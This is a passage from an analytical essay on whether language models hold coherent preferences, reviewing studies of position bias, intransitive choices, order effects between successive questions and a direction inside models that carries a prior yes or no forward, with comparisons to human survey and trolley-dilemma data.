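A model might also have a real preference combined with a habit of picking whichever option comes first. Let $d$ be the pull of the content toward $x$, in log-odds, and $b$ the pull toward the first option. The log-odds of picking $x$ are then $d + b$ when $x$ is first and $d - b$ when it is second. In the 90% and 10% example, $d$ is 0 and $b$ is 2.2. In the 95% and 70% example, $d$ is 1.9 and $b$ is about 1, so without the habit the model would pick $x$ 87% of the time, somewhat more than the pooled 82.5%. Averaging the probabilities moves the result toward 50%, and a strong habit can hide almost all of a clear preference. If $d$ is 1, the model would pick $x$ 73% of the time without the habit. With a habit of $b = 5$,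 it picks $x$ 99.8% of the time when $x$ is first and 1.8% when it is second, for an average of 51%.

The better fit after pooling doesn't settle the question. It is evidence against models ignoring the options altogether. If they did, the 50% pairs would be scattered at random and no utilities would predict them. But a habit that decides close calls would also produce 50% averages mainly between outcomes of similar value, and pooling would improve the fit in the same way.

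One way to tell indifference from habit is to improve an option slightly. If GPT-4o is exactly indifferent between a car and $3,000, it should prefer $3,500 to the car, since it presumably prefers $3,500 to $3,000. If it still answers "A" in both orders at $3,500, $5,000 and $7,000, then either its habit of choosing "A" is overriding its preferences or it has no precise ones. Mazeika and colleagues tried only three sums in this example, so the range in which GPT-4o answers "A" in both orders could be anywhere from a few dollars to almost $9,000 wide.

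Another way to test whether order effects express indifference is to let the model say that it has no preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a version of a dilemma test with two extra answers, "Equal" and "Depends", and reports how often models use them. If order effects express indifference, a model should pick "Equal", when it can, on the same pairs where it otherwise always answers "A". Mazeika and colleagues did not offer such an option.

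A third is to see whether the pull toward a letter is confined to true ties. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, come closest to doing this. They gave 12 models choices between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation, and checked the choices against the standard axioms of economic rationality. One of these, reflexivity, requires a chooser to value an option the same whatever its label. To test it, they paired each of 170 portfolios with itself. With $p_A$ and $p_B$ the probabilities of the two labels, the score is

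$$R = 1 - \frac{|p_A - p_B|}{p_A + p_B},$$

which is 1 if the model splits evenly and 0 if it always picks the same label. Nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1, so on average they gave one label more than 95% of the probability. GPT-4o scored 0.009 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.000.

When the options were truly tied, these models chose by label nearly every time, as the indifference hypothesis predicts. A constant habit of favoring one label would produce the same result, but it would also affect choices between unequal options. GPT-4o's score implies a pull toward one label of at least 5 in log-odds. By Buchanan and Foster's estimate of how strongly GPT-4o responds to return, a pull that size on every pair would outweigh an advantage of about 14 percentage points in expected annual return. GPT-4o would then choose mostly by label, and return and risk would explain little. In fact they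 explain its choices well (a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.82), and Buchanan and Foster report that position matters only when the portfolios are identical or nearly so. The indifference hypothesis therefore looks roughly right for GPT-4o choosing portfolios. Return and risk explain Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices much less well (0.43), so its pull toward one label may also affect choices between portfolios that clearly differ.

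The evidence from value dilemmas points the other way. Won and colleagues posed 18 dilemmas in Korean to nine models, 40 times each. Through Anthropic's subscription command-line client, Claude Opus 4.8 usually gave the same letter in both orders on 11 of the 18. An indifferent model would do that on about six by chance. Opus 4.8's count fell to seven when the researchers used Anthropic's programming interface directly, and to four when they also turned on reasoning. Its choices also became much more one-sided, going from 0.34 to 0.66 and then to 0.64 on a scale where 0 means an even split on every dilemma and 1 means the same choice every time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from usually giving the same letter in both orders on all 18 dilemmas to doing so on four.

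If the letter had expressed indifference, Opus 4.8 would have to be indifferent between the options in several dilemmas in one piece of software and prefer one of them in another. Most of the jump came from the change of software, with reasoning off both times, so it can't be explained mainly by reasoning giving the model a chance to form a view. Choosing the same letter in both orders therefore sometimes reflects a tie and sometimes a failure to engage with the question. Mazeika and colleagues have shown that it reflects a tie in at least one case, but not that this is the general explanation.

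### What a good fit can hide

Even if pooling handled order perfectly, a utility model that fits well might poorly predict what the model would choose elsewhere. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* by having Claude Opus 4.6 write seven versions of each outcome they took from the list in *Utility Engineering*, ordered from worst to best (for example, from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one). They kept 100 of these series after checks that included asking GPT-5.5 to recover the intended order. They then compared every version with 30 other statements, ten times in each order at temperature 0.

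If a model prefers a mediocre generator to some other outcome, it should also prefer a good generator to that outcome. So on a ladder of increasingly good outcomes, the win rate against a given statement should never fall from one rung to the next. Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of the seven-step win-rate curves met this condition. Even so, a curve that never falls fitted the win rates closely, with an average $R^2$ of 0.932, and models that compared two rungs directly picked the better one 97.3% of the time. A model can therefore pick rung five over rung four, rung four over an outside statement, and that statement over rung five. A random sample of triples from a fixed list would rarely catch this cycle.

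The 59.5% average is easy to misread, however, because one changed answer out of 20 at one rung can fail a curve, while curves that don't rise at all pass. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest, at 80.1%, with notably flat curves, and a model whose answers didn't depend on the rung would score 100%. The lowest score, 10.1%, went to a base model that the researchers scored by its probabilities instead of sampled answers. Probabilities almost never tie exactly, so minute dips counted as failures. I would trust the comparisons between similar models more than the average.

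Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, think the inconsistencies come from several consistent rankings inside one model. Suppose a model answers a third of the time from each of three rankings: $A$ over $B$ over $C$, $B$ over $C$ over $A$, and $C$ over $A$ over $B$. It will prefer $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$, each two thirds of the time, although every answer comes from a consistent ranking. Two opposite rankings used equally often would give 50% on every pair, which is another way a model can look indifferent.

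Researchers asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair from lists of 50 items, using four wordings and both orders. Two of the lists were factual (the populations of cities and the half-lives of isotopes) and two were matters of judgment (how funny jokes are, and whom a runaway car should hit). One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Inconsistencies remained in every combination of model and list even when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time, so order effects cannot fully explain them.

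Their formal test is weaker than they suggest. It checks a rule called strong stochastic transitivity, which says that if $x$ usually beats $y$ and $y$ usually beats $z$, then $x$ must beat $z$ at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Chawla and colleagues write that every random utility model obeys this rule, including Thurstone's. That is true if all outcomes have the same variance, but Mazeika and colleagues let the variances differ. Suppose $x$, $y$ and $z$ have means of 1, 0.5 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 3. Then $x$ beats $y$ almost always and $y$ beats $z$ 57% of the time, but $x$ beats $z$ only 63% of the time, which breaks the rule without any cycle. Real cycles like the one with the athlete do contradict Thurstone's model, so part of the objection still holds.

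To estimate the number of rankings, the researchers fitted

$$P(x \succ y) = \sum_k \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{xk} - \theta_{yk})\right],$$

where ranking $k$ has weight $\pi_k$ and scores $\theta$, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\alpha_k$ is the share of answers that are coin tosses. On the runaway-car dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B needed one ranking, Gemma 3 12B about two and DeepSeek-R1 14B nearly five. This mixture often predicted choices better than a single ranking did. Whether the extra rankings are rival moral outlooks is doubtful, because they also turned up where there is a right answer. OLMo 3 7B needed nearly five to account for its answers about which city has more people. Some of the rankings are probably just patterns of error. The counts near five are also the least reliable, since the method recovered the true number in simulations only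 up to four.

The evidence closest to moral judgment comes from *Do large language models rank moral values*, which tested five models on pairs of short stories. Each story in a pair was about a violation of a different moral principle, out of seven that included loyalty, fairness and not causing physical harm. The models had to say which violation was worse. Each model produced 12 sets of choices, one for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders. In 60% of the 60 sets, the majority choices fitted a single ranking of the principles. In 13%, they fitted a single ranking and the majority choice on every pair had a probability of at least 90%.

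Seven principles make 21 pairs. A model that chose at random within each pair would produce a consistent ranking with probability $7!/2^{21}$, or about once in 400 sets, so a rate of 60% shows a good deal of structure. This rate also conflicts less than it seems to with Mazeika and colleagues' figure of cycles in 1% of triples. Seven principles contain 35 triples, so up to about a third of such sets could have at least one cycle.

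When the researchers reversed the order of the stories in each pair, 26 of the 30 comparisons gave a different ranking or a different set of violations. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm moved from the worst of the seven violations to the second least bad. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with the same result in three of its six comparisons. The researchers used the probabilities of the first token, with no reasoning beforehand, and position effects tend to be strongest in that setting.

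When the researchers averaged each model's choices over severity and order, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. The researchers call the averaged ranking an illusion. That seems too strong, as an average can describe a real tendency that no single case displays. But a user presents one case in one order, so the averaged ranking is a poor guide to the verdict they will get.

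Changing the type of answer causes similar problems. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether six models' numerical judgments of what things are worth fit a single set of dollar values across different kinds of question. None of the models' judgments did, and sometimes the preferred offer changed too. The study had no human comparison, and people might fail the same test.

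### Do the preferences affect anything else?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure of Mazeika and colleagues on seven newer models. They covered four topics: saving the lives of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, and different animal species, and government policies. The resulting utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. The model ranked this outcome high in some cases and low in others. Three judge models compared the entries written for high- and low-ranked outcomes without knowing which was which.

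Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6%) and had no clear advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Adding a plea to do well raised the win rate to 76.8%, so the judges could detect extra effort. The promised outcomes also had some effect, because entries written to fund something harmful won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no stated outcome.

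Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices do not prove motives, but I think their result is narrower. A conscientious translator would do equally good work whether the prize went to Peru or to Portugal, and could still prefer one of them. A preference might also show in things other than effort. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models often name their highest-utility option in open-ended questions, which is closer to what I would expect from a preference. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' donation advice and refusals followed their preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. So the experiment eases the worry about the ten-for-one trade in lives only by suggesting that such a ranking does not change how well a model does its work.

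### Which kinds of coherence grow with scale

The finding about cycles has held up. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models from ten companies and had each model carry out the task it chose. For example, models chose between a shorter and a longer list to alphabetize, or between two questions to answer. More capable models had fewer cycles and stronger preferences. Besides averaging, Wang and colleagues estimated the effect of position separately, found that it was large in several models, and calculated the strength of preferences without it. However, they studied choices among tasks, and moral questions came up mainly as requests for ethical judgments, which all 20 models ranked well below average.

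Independence from labels doesn't show the same trend. Buchanan and Foster's sample includes three pairs of models that differ mainly in size. The table gives their scores for transitivity, reflexivity, and whether adding a clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the original two unchanged. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Smaller → larger model | Transitivity | Reflexivity | Unaffected by a worse third option |
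|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B → 70B | 0.994 → 1.000 | 0.836 → 0.269 | 0.920 → 0.763 |
| Qwen3, 8B → 14B | 0.957 → 0.983 | 0.014 → 0.001 | 0.644 → 0.322 |
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-4o | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.008 → 0.009 | 0.586 → 0.301 |

In every pair of models, the larger one is at least as transitive and more easily swayed by an irrelevant option. Its reflexivity is lower or about the same. This is partly because larger models are more decisive in general. Llama 70B responds about four times as strongly to expected return as Llama 8B. If its pull toward a label grew in proportion, its reflexivity score would fall even though the label mattered no more relative to the content. That would explain a decline in reflexivity, but it gives no reason to expect an improvement.

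Ajayi and colleagues found no steady improvement with size either. Without reasoning, the share of curves that never fell was 25.3% for GPT-5.4 Nano, 54.1% for Mini and 41.3% for the full GPT-5.4. With reasoning, it was 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. Nano gained more from reasoning than from an increase in size to either larger model. The full model with reasoning did no better than Llama 3.1 8B without it (60.0%). Ajayi and colleagues suspect that training small models on the outputs of larger ones makes the small ones more consistent. With reasoning, GLM-4.5 dropped from 79.5% to 70.7%.

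Larger models are more decisive and have fewer cycles, at least once researchers remove the effect of position. There is no good evidence that they become indifferent to labels or irrelevant options, or that their choices respond more consistently when an outcome improves. Nobody has compared small and large models on the ranking of moral principles. Tennant and colleagues found flips in moral advice in models more capable than any in *Utility Engineering*, which suggests that scale alone doesn't remove them. Whether carryover between questions shrinks with scale is a separate matter.

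Newer models have replaced every model that Mazeika and colleagues tested. Wang and colleagues found the same trend in cycles and decisiveness in a set of models that goes up to GPT-5.4, but the indifference hypothesis still depends on the older models. Its worked example comes from GPT-4o, and its best supporting evidence, from Buchanan and Foster's portfolios, is also clearest for GPT-4o. The strongest evidence against it comes from two more recent models, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

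## Does a model's verdict on one question change its verdict on the next?

The preference tests gave the model each choice in a fresh conversation, so no earlier answer could affect it. In an ordinary conversation, a user might ask whether it is wrong to read a partner's messages and then whether a parent may read a child's. The first verdict is still in the context when the model judges the second case, so it could affect the second verdict. Studies of such carryover in people suggest what patterns to look for in models.

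### Carryover in people

*Quantum Circuit Components for Cognitive Decision-Making* recounts a 1997 Gallup poll in which 1,002 respondents rated Clinton and Gore. Half heard the questions in each order, so the two groups should have held similar views to begin with. Clinton's rating was 50% when he came first and 57% when he came second, while Gore's was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. The gap between them was therefore 18 points when comparing their ratings in first position, but only 3 points in second position.

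A simple rule fits these numbers. Suppose that some people just repeat their first answer, and the rest answer the second question as they would have if they had heard it alone. If $r$ is the share who repeat, then

$$\text{second rating} = r \times \text{first rating} + (1-r) \times \text{own tendency}.$$

For Clinton, $57 = 68r + 50(1-r)$, which gives $r = 0.39$. For Gore, $60 = 50r + 68(1-r)$, which gives $r = 0.44$. A single value of $r$ near 0.4 therefore accounts for both shifts. The two estimates are this close partly by luck, because with about 500 people in each group, each has a standard error of about 0.17.

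The rule fits other data less well. It implies that a rating should shift a lot when the two questions get very different answers, and hardly at all when they get similar ones. Kang cites human data in which the size of the shift and the size of the gap had a correlation of only 0.04. Copying also describes some large effects poorly. Stark et al. recount a 1948 experiment in which 37% of Americans said they would let Communist reporters into the United States, but 73% said so after first being asked whether a country like Russia should admit American reporters. Even if everyone had said yes to the question about Russia, $r$ would have to be 0.57. More likely, people who had just claimed a right for their own side found it awkward to refuse it to the other, so they applied the principle behind their first answer rather than copying the answer itself.

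The order in which people judge two moral dilemmas can affect their verdicts on one much more than on the other. In the switch case of the trolley problem, someone can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one. In the push case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person off a bridge into its path. *Order Effects in Moral Judgments* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2011) reviews experiments that used both cases. In one, by Lanteri and colleagues, 94% of participants accepted pulling the switch when that case came first, and 78% did when it came after the push case. Acceptance of pushing stayed at 46 to 48% in either order. To fit these results, the $r$ in the repetition rule would have to be about a third for the switch case and near zero for the push case.

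A modified rule, in which only a "no" carries over to the next case, fits better. Suppose that people who say no to one case repeat that answer a third of the time on the next, and that people otherwise judge each case afresh. About half of those who start with the push case say no to it, so acceptance of the switch should fall to 77%. Hardly anyone who starts with the switch says no, so acceptance of pushing should fall only from 46% to 45%. Both predictions are close to what Lanteri and colleagues found.

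Wiegmann and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 50 participants in Göttingen. They put three further cases between the push case and the switch case, so that each case differed only slightly from the one before. Participants rated on a scale from 1 to 6 whether the main character should act. The switch case averaged 4.08 when it came first and 2.68 when it came last, and the share who approved fell from 68% to 32%. The push case averaged 2.16 in both orders. Of the 20 people who began by rejecting the push, 17 went on to reject the switch, although only 15% of a separate group rejected the switch when they saw it alone. Initial rejections carried over much more often than in the study by Lanteri and colleagues. Wiegmann and colleagues think the small steps made it hard to see any case as fundamentally different from the one before, but they did not test this by varying the size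 of the steps.

This is the most suggestive human result for the conjecture about AI values, because the first case people saw determined their verdicts on a whole series of cases. But the effect went in only one direction, since seeing the switch case first did not make people willing to push.

Wiegmann and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that people seem to need a reason to forbid something but usually not to permit it, and a reason such as "you must not kill an innocent person" applies to every later case. The other is that the push case may arouse a strong emotion that affects later judgments. They could not distinguish between the two with their experiment.

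Carryover can also push verdicts apart. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) reports five studies in which 1,023 participants, nearly all laypeople, decided pairs of life-or-death legal cases. In one pair, a patient wanted to die in a hospital so that surgeons could use the patient's organs, and the two cases differed in whether the patient had multiple sclerosis or long-term depression. Across the pairs, the verdict on one case stayed the same and the verdict on the other depended on the order, as with the trolley. In some pairs, though, the unstable verdict moved away from the earlier one, which a wish to appear consistent would not produce. The researchers suspected that one case draws attention to a fact people would otherwise overlook in the other, but the effect did not appear when they drew attention to such facts directly, and nobody has a good explanation for it.

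### A first answer that differs by one token

Armstrong's study, the source of the chess example, is the most careful measurement of carryover in models. It covers 19 post-trained chat models and three base models that each match one of the 19. All 22 are open-weight, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Armstrong chose 120 subjects, 30 each from activities, foods, animals and social groups, and wrote six yes/no questions for each group. The questions include whether chess is a sport, a game or physically demanding, and whether most politicians are honest, competent or overpaid. Pairing each question with every other about the same subject, in both orders, gives 3,600 pairs.

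In the main version, the model has developer instructions to answer as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey, using only "Yes" or "No". Armstrong then inserts "Yes" or "No" as the first answer and measures the coupling, which is the log-odds of a "yes" to the second question after "Yes" minus the log-odds after "No".

The repetition rule illustrates the scale of the coupling. Suppose a respondent with $r = 0.4$ would say yes to the second question half the time if it came alone. After a first "yes", the chance of a second "yes" is $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 70\%$. After a first "no", it is 30%. The log-odds are 0.85 and −0.85, so the coupling is 1.7. Repetition makes the coupling positive whatever the respondent's own tendency, so a negative coupling requires some other effect.

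Armstrong also reports the average change in the probability of "yes", ignoring direction. It was between 6 and 22 percentage points in 18 of the 19 chat models. The exception was the tiny Qwen3-0.6B, which changed by 71 points. Its coupling was positive on every pair, so it mostly repeated the word it had apparently said before.

Carryover shrinks at first as models grow, then levels off. The median change was 17 points for chat models under 5 billion parameters, 9 points for those with 7 to 9 billion, and 8 points for those with 14 billion or more. Part of the decline may come from larger models being more certain, since the same shift in log-odds changes a probability less when it is near 0 or 1. The change for Llama fell from 17 points at 8 billion parameters to 6 at 70 billion, but for Qwen2.5 it was 12 points at both 14 billion and 72 billion. All of these models are much smaller or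 older than today's leading systems.

An earlier question and answer can shift a model's answer even when the model gives a near-certain answer to the question alone. When Qwen2.5-32B was asked only the second question, it gave one answer at least 99% probability in 91% of the pairs. Putting the first question and its answer before the second still changed the probabilities by 7 points on average. If the near-certain answers had never moved, the other 9% would have had to change by about 80 points on average, which is hard to believe.

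### Why the push often goes the other way

In 15 of the 19 chat models, fewer than half of the pairs had positive coupling (only 19% in Llama 3.1 8B). In these models, a first "yes" more often made a second "yes" less likely, the opposite of what Armstrong's term "self-commitment" might suggest.

Negative coupling can be consistent, because a yes to one question can be a reason to answer no to the next. Suppose a respondent thinks a tomato is either a fruit or a vegetable but not both. The respondent should answer no to "Would you call tomato a vegetable?" after calling it a fruit, and yes after denying that it is a fruit. With a 5% chance of giving the wrong answer in each case, the log-odds of "yes" are −2.9 and 2.9, and the coupling is about −5.9. Negative coupling also makes sense for "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess mainly a hobby?" But a consistent respondent should show strong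 positive coupling between "Are most judges honest?" and "Are most judges trustworthy?" Consistency requires the right sign on each pair, so the share of pairs with positive coupling doesn't measure it.

But competition can't be the whole explanation. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, only 12% of pairs had positive coupling. A consistent respondent would show positive coupling for nearly all pairs of the five favorable traits in the social-group questions (being honest, trustworthy, competent, respected and caring about the public good). These pairs make up about a sixth of the whole set. Since 12% is less than a sixth, some of them must have had the wrong sign, even if they included every positive pair in the study.

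The instructions also matter. When Armstrong told the same model that it was a helpful assistant instead of an adult taking a survey, the share of positive pairs rose from 12% to 81%, so at least 69% of the pairs changed sign. Whether honesty goes with trustworthiness does not depend on who is answering, so for any of those pairs that has a correct sign, the model was wrong under one of the two prompts. Five other models changed much less in the same comparison. The largest change among them was in Qwen2.5-7B, from 44% to 62%.

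Many of the negative signs seem to come from post-training. The three base models had positive coupling on 63%, 74% and 93% of pairs, and their chat versions on 44%, 52% and 48%. Base models behave more like the repetition rule, perhaps because runs of the same answer are common in the text they learned from. Three pairs of models are too few to show that this holds in general, and Armstrong did not investigate what in post-training causes the change.

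Counting signs also gives every pair equal weight, however little the answer changes. On average across the 19 chat models, about two thirds of the second answers had a probability of at least 99% when the question was asked alone, so many of the signs come from changes that no user would see.

### One direction inside the model

Armstrong also traced how the first answer affects the second. For each token, a model has an internal state, a long list of numbers that each layer of the network reads and adds to. Armstrong recorded this state at the answer token, once with "Yes" there and once with "No". Subtracting one list from the other gives a direction, which shows how the answer to that question changes the model's internal state.

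Pairs of questions with more similar directions tended to have more positive coupling. The rank correlation between directional similarity and coupling ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across the models, for subjects that Armstrong had not used in choosing which layer to examine. It stayed positive after Armstrong controlled for similar wording, and it was close to zero in 10 of 12 models with random weights. Each question's direction comes from that question alone, before the model sees a second one, so the similarity between directions can be used to predict coupling in advance.

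Most of these directions share a common part. Armstrong averaged them into a single direction $g$ for each model and then removed it. If $h$ is the internal state at some token and $g$ has length 1, the edit is

$$h \leftarrow h - \big((h \cdot g) - m\big)\, g,$$

where $m$ is the average of $h \cdot g$ on ordinary text. The state keeps everything except its position along $g$, which the edit resets to a typical value. Armstrong applied this in the layers where later tokens pick up the first answer. At most 15% of the coupling remained in any chat model. Removing a random direction instead left 75% or more.

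The direction is the same whether the questions are about darts, kale or clergy. The part of each question's direction that was not shared accounted for at most 16% of the coupling. A record of the model's views would differ by topic, so this suggests that the model mostly carries forward something like "the last answer was yes" and little of what the answer was about.

The second question largely determines the sign of the coupling, though the first answer's subject still matters a little. Armstrong added the same small push along $g$ to the model's state and measured how the next answer changed. The push shifted the answer toward "yes" on some questions and toward "no" on others, and a question's shift predicted the sign of its couplings well in most models. How strongly the first question moved the state along $g$ predicted almost nothing. The answer shifted in the opposite direction to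 the push on 0 to 21% of questions in the base models, 14 to 49% in their chat versions, and 96% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507.

In the three smallest chat models, all of the direction's effect came through the ten most important attention heads, which are the parts of the network that bring information forward from earlier tokens. In the models with 70 billion parameters or more, the top ten accounted for only 28 to 40% of the effect. A correction that targets a few heads in a small model would therefore probably fail in a large one.

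Removing $g$ everywhere made Gemma-2-27B's perplexity, the usual measure of how poorly a model predicts text, about 15 times worse and cut its score on the MMLU knowledge test by 23 points. Most of the damage came from removing $g$ at the first token, where many models direct surplus attention. When Armstrong left that token alone, perplexity rose by at most 1.3% in 18 of the 19 chat models, and the coupling still nearly vanished.

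The edit also affects answers to questions asked on their own. With the first token left unedited, Qwen3-1.7B still reversed 40% of these answers and Qwen3-4B reversed 34%, while most models reversed less than 10%. So in some models $g$ is partly a general lean toward yes or no, which fits Huang's earlier finding that habits of answering drive many yes/no verdicts. Armstrong warns against using the edit without testing it on the task at hand, and notes that it may be undesirable where a model should stay consistent across turns. For example, someone who asks whether a tomato is a fruit and then whether it is a vegetable presumably wants the second answer to take account of the first.

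The design has two limits for studying value judgments. First, Armstrong inserted both possible answers to each first question. Every question in the study appears as both a first and a second question, so the model was nearly certain of its answer to about two thirds of the first questions too. For those, it would give one of the inserted answers less than 1% of the time, so the coupling compares a normal conversation with one that would practically never occur. An answer that the model generates, with its reasons, might also affect its next answer differently than a bare "Yes" does. Second, few of the questions are moral. "Are most bankers overpaid?" comes close, but "Is a penguin graceful?" does not, and none of the 3,600 pairs is about what someone should do.

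### The QQ equality and near-certain answers

The Clinton–Gore poll has another regularity, which is easy to miss. The share of respondents who gave different answers about the two politicians was 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other, although the ratings themselves moved by 7 and 8 points. The cognitive scientists Wang and Busemeyer predicted this from a model of judgment that borrows its mathematics from quantum physics, and the result is known as the quantum question equality, or QQ equality:

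$$q = P_{AB}(\text{answers differ}) - P_{BA}(\text{answers differ}) = 0,$$

where $AB$ means that question $A$ came first. The equality allows large order effects, but it requires that the two answers clash equally often in both orders. It held approximately across 72 human datasets, mostly national surveys.

Despite its name, the equality doesn't require people's minds to work like quantum systems. Kang proves that the simple repetition rule satisfies it exactly. People who repeat their first answer never give different answers to the two questions, and everyone else does so equally often in either order, so the total is the same. In the Clinton–Gore poll, the rule with $r = 0.4$ predicts that answers differ 30% of the time if each person's own views of the two men are unrelated, but they differed only 22% of the time. The lower figure makes sense if people who trust one of them tend to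 trust the other.

The equality can fail when only one kind of answer sticks. Kang derives a formula for this case: $q$ equals the difference between how sticky "no" and "yes" are, multiplied by the difference between the two questions' ratings. If a "no" sticks a third of the time and a "yes" never does, people would give different answers to the two cases 53% of the time when they judge the switch case first, and 37% of the time when they judge the push case first. The QQ equality therefore seems a poor standard for moral dilemmas, at least where one answer carries over more than the other, and a model that violates it might be behaving much as people do.

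Kang tested the equality on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model that changed sign in Armstrong's study. The 18 question pairs included ten from old opinion surveys, three copies with other names swapped in, and five new pairs. Like Armstrong, Kang wrote each possible first answer into the model's turn. But Kang then weighted the two resulting conversations by how likely the model was to give each first answer, to measure the order effect that would occur in practice.

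Within a tolerance of ±0.02, the model satisfied the equality on 5 pairs and broke it on 13. These results are hard to interpret because the model was nearly certain of its answers on 17 of the 18 pairs. In human surveys, a 50% rating comes from people who disagree, and question order can change some of their answers. A model that gives 99.99% probability to one answer has almost no such variation for question order to act on.

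A model's near-certainty can completely hide an order effect. On three of the five pairs that satisfied the equality, changing the order had no effect. But when Kang gave the model the role of a survey respondent, its answers to one of those three pairs always matched in one order and always clashed in the other, the largest violation mathematically possible. The earlier stability did not show how close the model was to changing its answers. On another of the five pairs, the chance of "yes" to each question moved by 39 percentage points between orders, so satisfying the equality did not mean that order was irrelevant.

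The answer labels also affected the results. For the survey questions, Kang had the model answer with "A" or "B" and tried both ways of assigning the letters. On one pair, $q$ was −0.56 with one assignment and 0.92 with the other, so the average of 0.18 is far from both. On four of the 13 pairs tested this way, swapping the letters changed whether the model passed.

Reporting probabilities, log-odds, and how often the most likely answer changes would avoid most of the trouble. However, Kang tested only one small model, and Armstrong's comparison suggests that its answers are unusually sensitive to the role it plays.

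### Sequences of moral dilemmas

The natural next step would be to give models a series of moral dilemmas and compare each verdict with the verdict on the same dilemma alone. Few studies have tried anything similar. Huang asked each question in a fresh conversation to avoid carryover. Tennant and colleagues let the model's replies accumulate, but all of them concerned one dilemma. *Think Before You Lie* (2026), which studies whether models recommend deception when honesty has a downside, presented each dilemma in isolation and lists as a limitation that it did not test whether a series would change the answers. It cites a 1968 finding that people judge a bad deed less severely after a worse one, which is another case of successive verdicts diverging.

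The closest attempt is by Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Staircase of Ethics*. They had GPT-4o write 3,302 stories, each with five dilemmas in which the stakes rise. In their illustrative example, someone who badly needs money finds a wallet and must decide whether to return it. Then a stranger who doesn't seem to recognize the wallet claims it, and finally the stranger pulls a knife. Nine models chose between two actions at each step, with the earlier steps and their own earlier choices in the context. Wu and colleagues classified each action by the moral value it served, such as care, fairness or loyalty, and tracked how often the models chose each value when it was available.

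On a scale from −0.5 (always avoided) to 0.5 (always chosen), care stayed between 0.13 and 0.24 at every step for every model. Scores for other values changed more. Fairness rose from 0.03 to 0.18 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Claude 3.5 Haiku went from slightly favoring sanctity to avoiding it. These changes can't be attributed to carryover, because the dilemmas changed too. A model with no memory of earlier steps might well favor fairness more once someone in the dilemma has a knife.

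Wu and colleagues also ran the dilemmas with each step shown alone and with all five steps shown at once. They report that models judging each step alone tended to choose care, with little coherence from one step to the next. When models saw all five together, they tended to settle on one principle, such as utilitarianism, and apply it rigidly. When they saw only the earlier steps and their own choices, they adapted more while staying coherent, which the researchers see as the closest to human moral development.

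The result for all five steps at once is the most interesting for the conjecture because it sounds like a small version of a conflict among values giving way to a single rule. But a model that sees everything in advance has more information as well as more cases, and may be planning for where the story is going. Such descriptions also omit how many verdicts the earlier steps changed and how many would change on a rerun. Because the model's choices and the story so far appear together, the design can't separate the effect of the model's own earlier choice on a later verdict from the effect of reading about the earlier events.

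The trolley cases would make a cleaner test, because human results exist for comparison and the possible patterns predict different changes.

| Pattern of carryover | Approval of the switch, after the push case | Approval of pushing, after the switch case |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the first answer | falls | rises |
| Only a "no" sticks, as in people | falls | hardly changes |
| Verdicts move apart | rises | falls |

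Each model would judge the two cases in both orders and also each case alone, answering in its own words to avoid a bias toward "yes" or "no". A further condition would include the first case but leave out the model's verdict on it. If the second verdict changed only when the first verdict was in the context, the change would depend on the model's earlier answer and not just on reading the first case. The test would need unfamiliar dilemmas with the same structure as the famous cases, because models have read a great deal about those cases, including about this order effect.

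A test for order effects also needs enough runs. If a model's approval of the switch fell from 94% to 78%, as in the study by Lanteri and colleagues, the flip rate between single runs in the two orders would be less than 3 percentage points above the rate from noise. Comparing the approval rates directly would need about 70 runs in each order to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, which is a small number by current standards. The test would also need dilemmas on which the model gives each answer at least some of the time.

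## How firmly do models keep an answer they have already given?

Carryover links two different questions, so a more direct way to test whether an answer sticks is to ask the same question twice, with the model's first answer either in the context or left out. Chatbot users complain that models defend wrong answers, and also that they drop right ones as soon as someone objects. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues at Google DeepMind and University College London found both faults in the same models. Their questions were factual, mostly about the latitudes of cities, so the results are only a starting point for value judgments.

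### Showing or hiding the first answer

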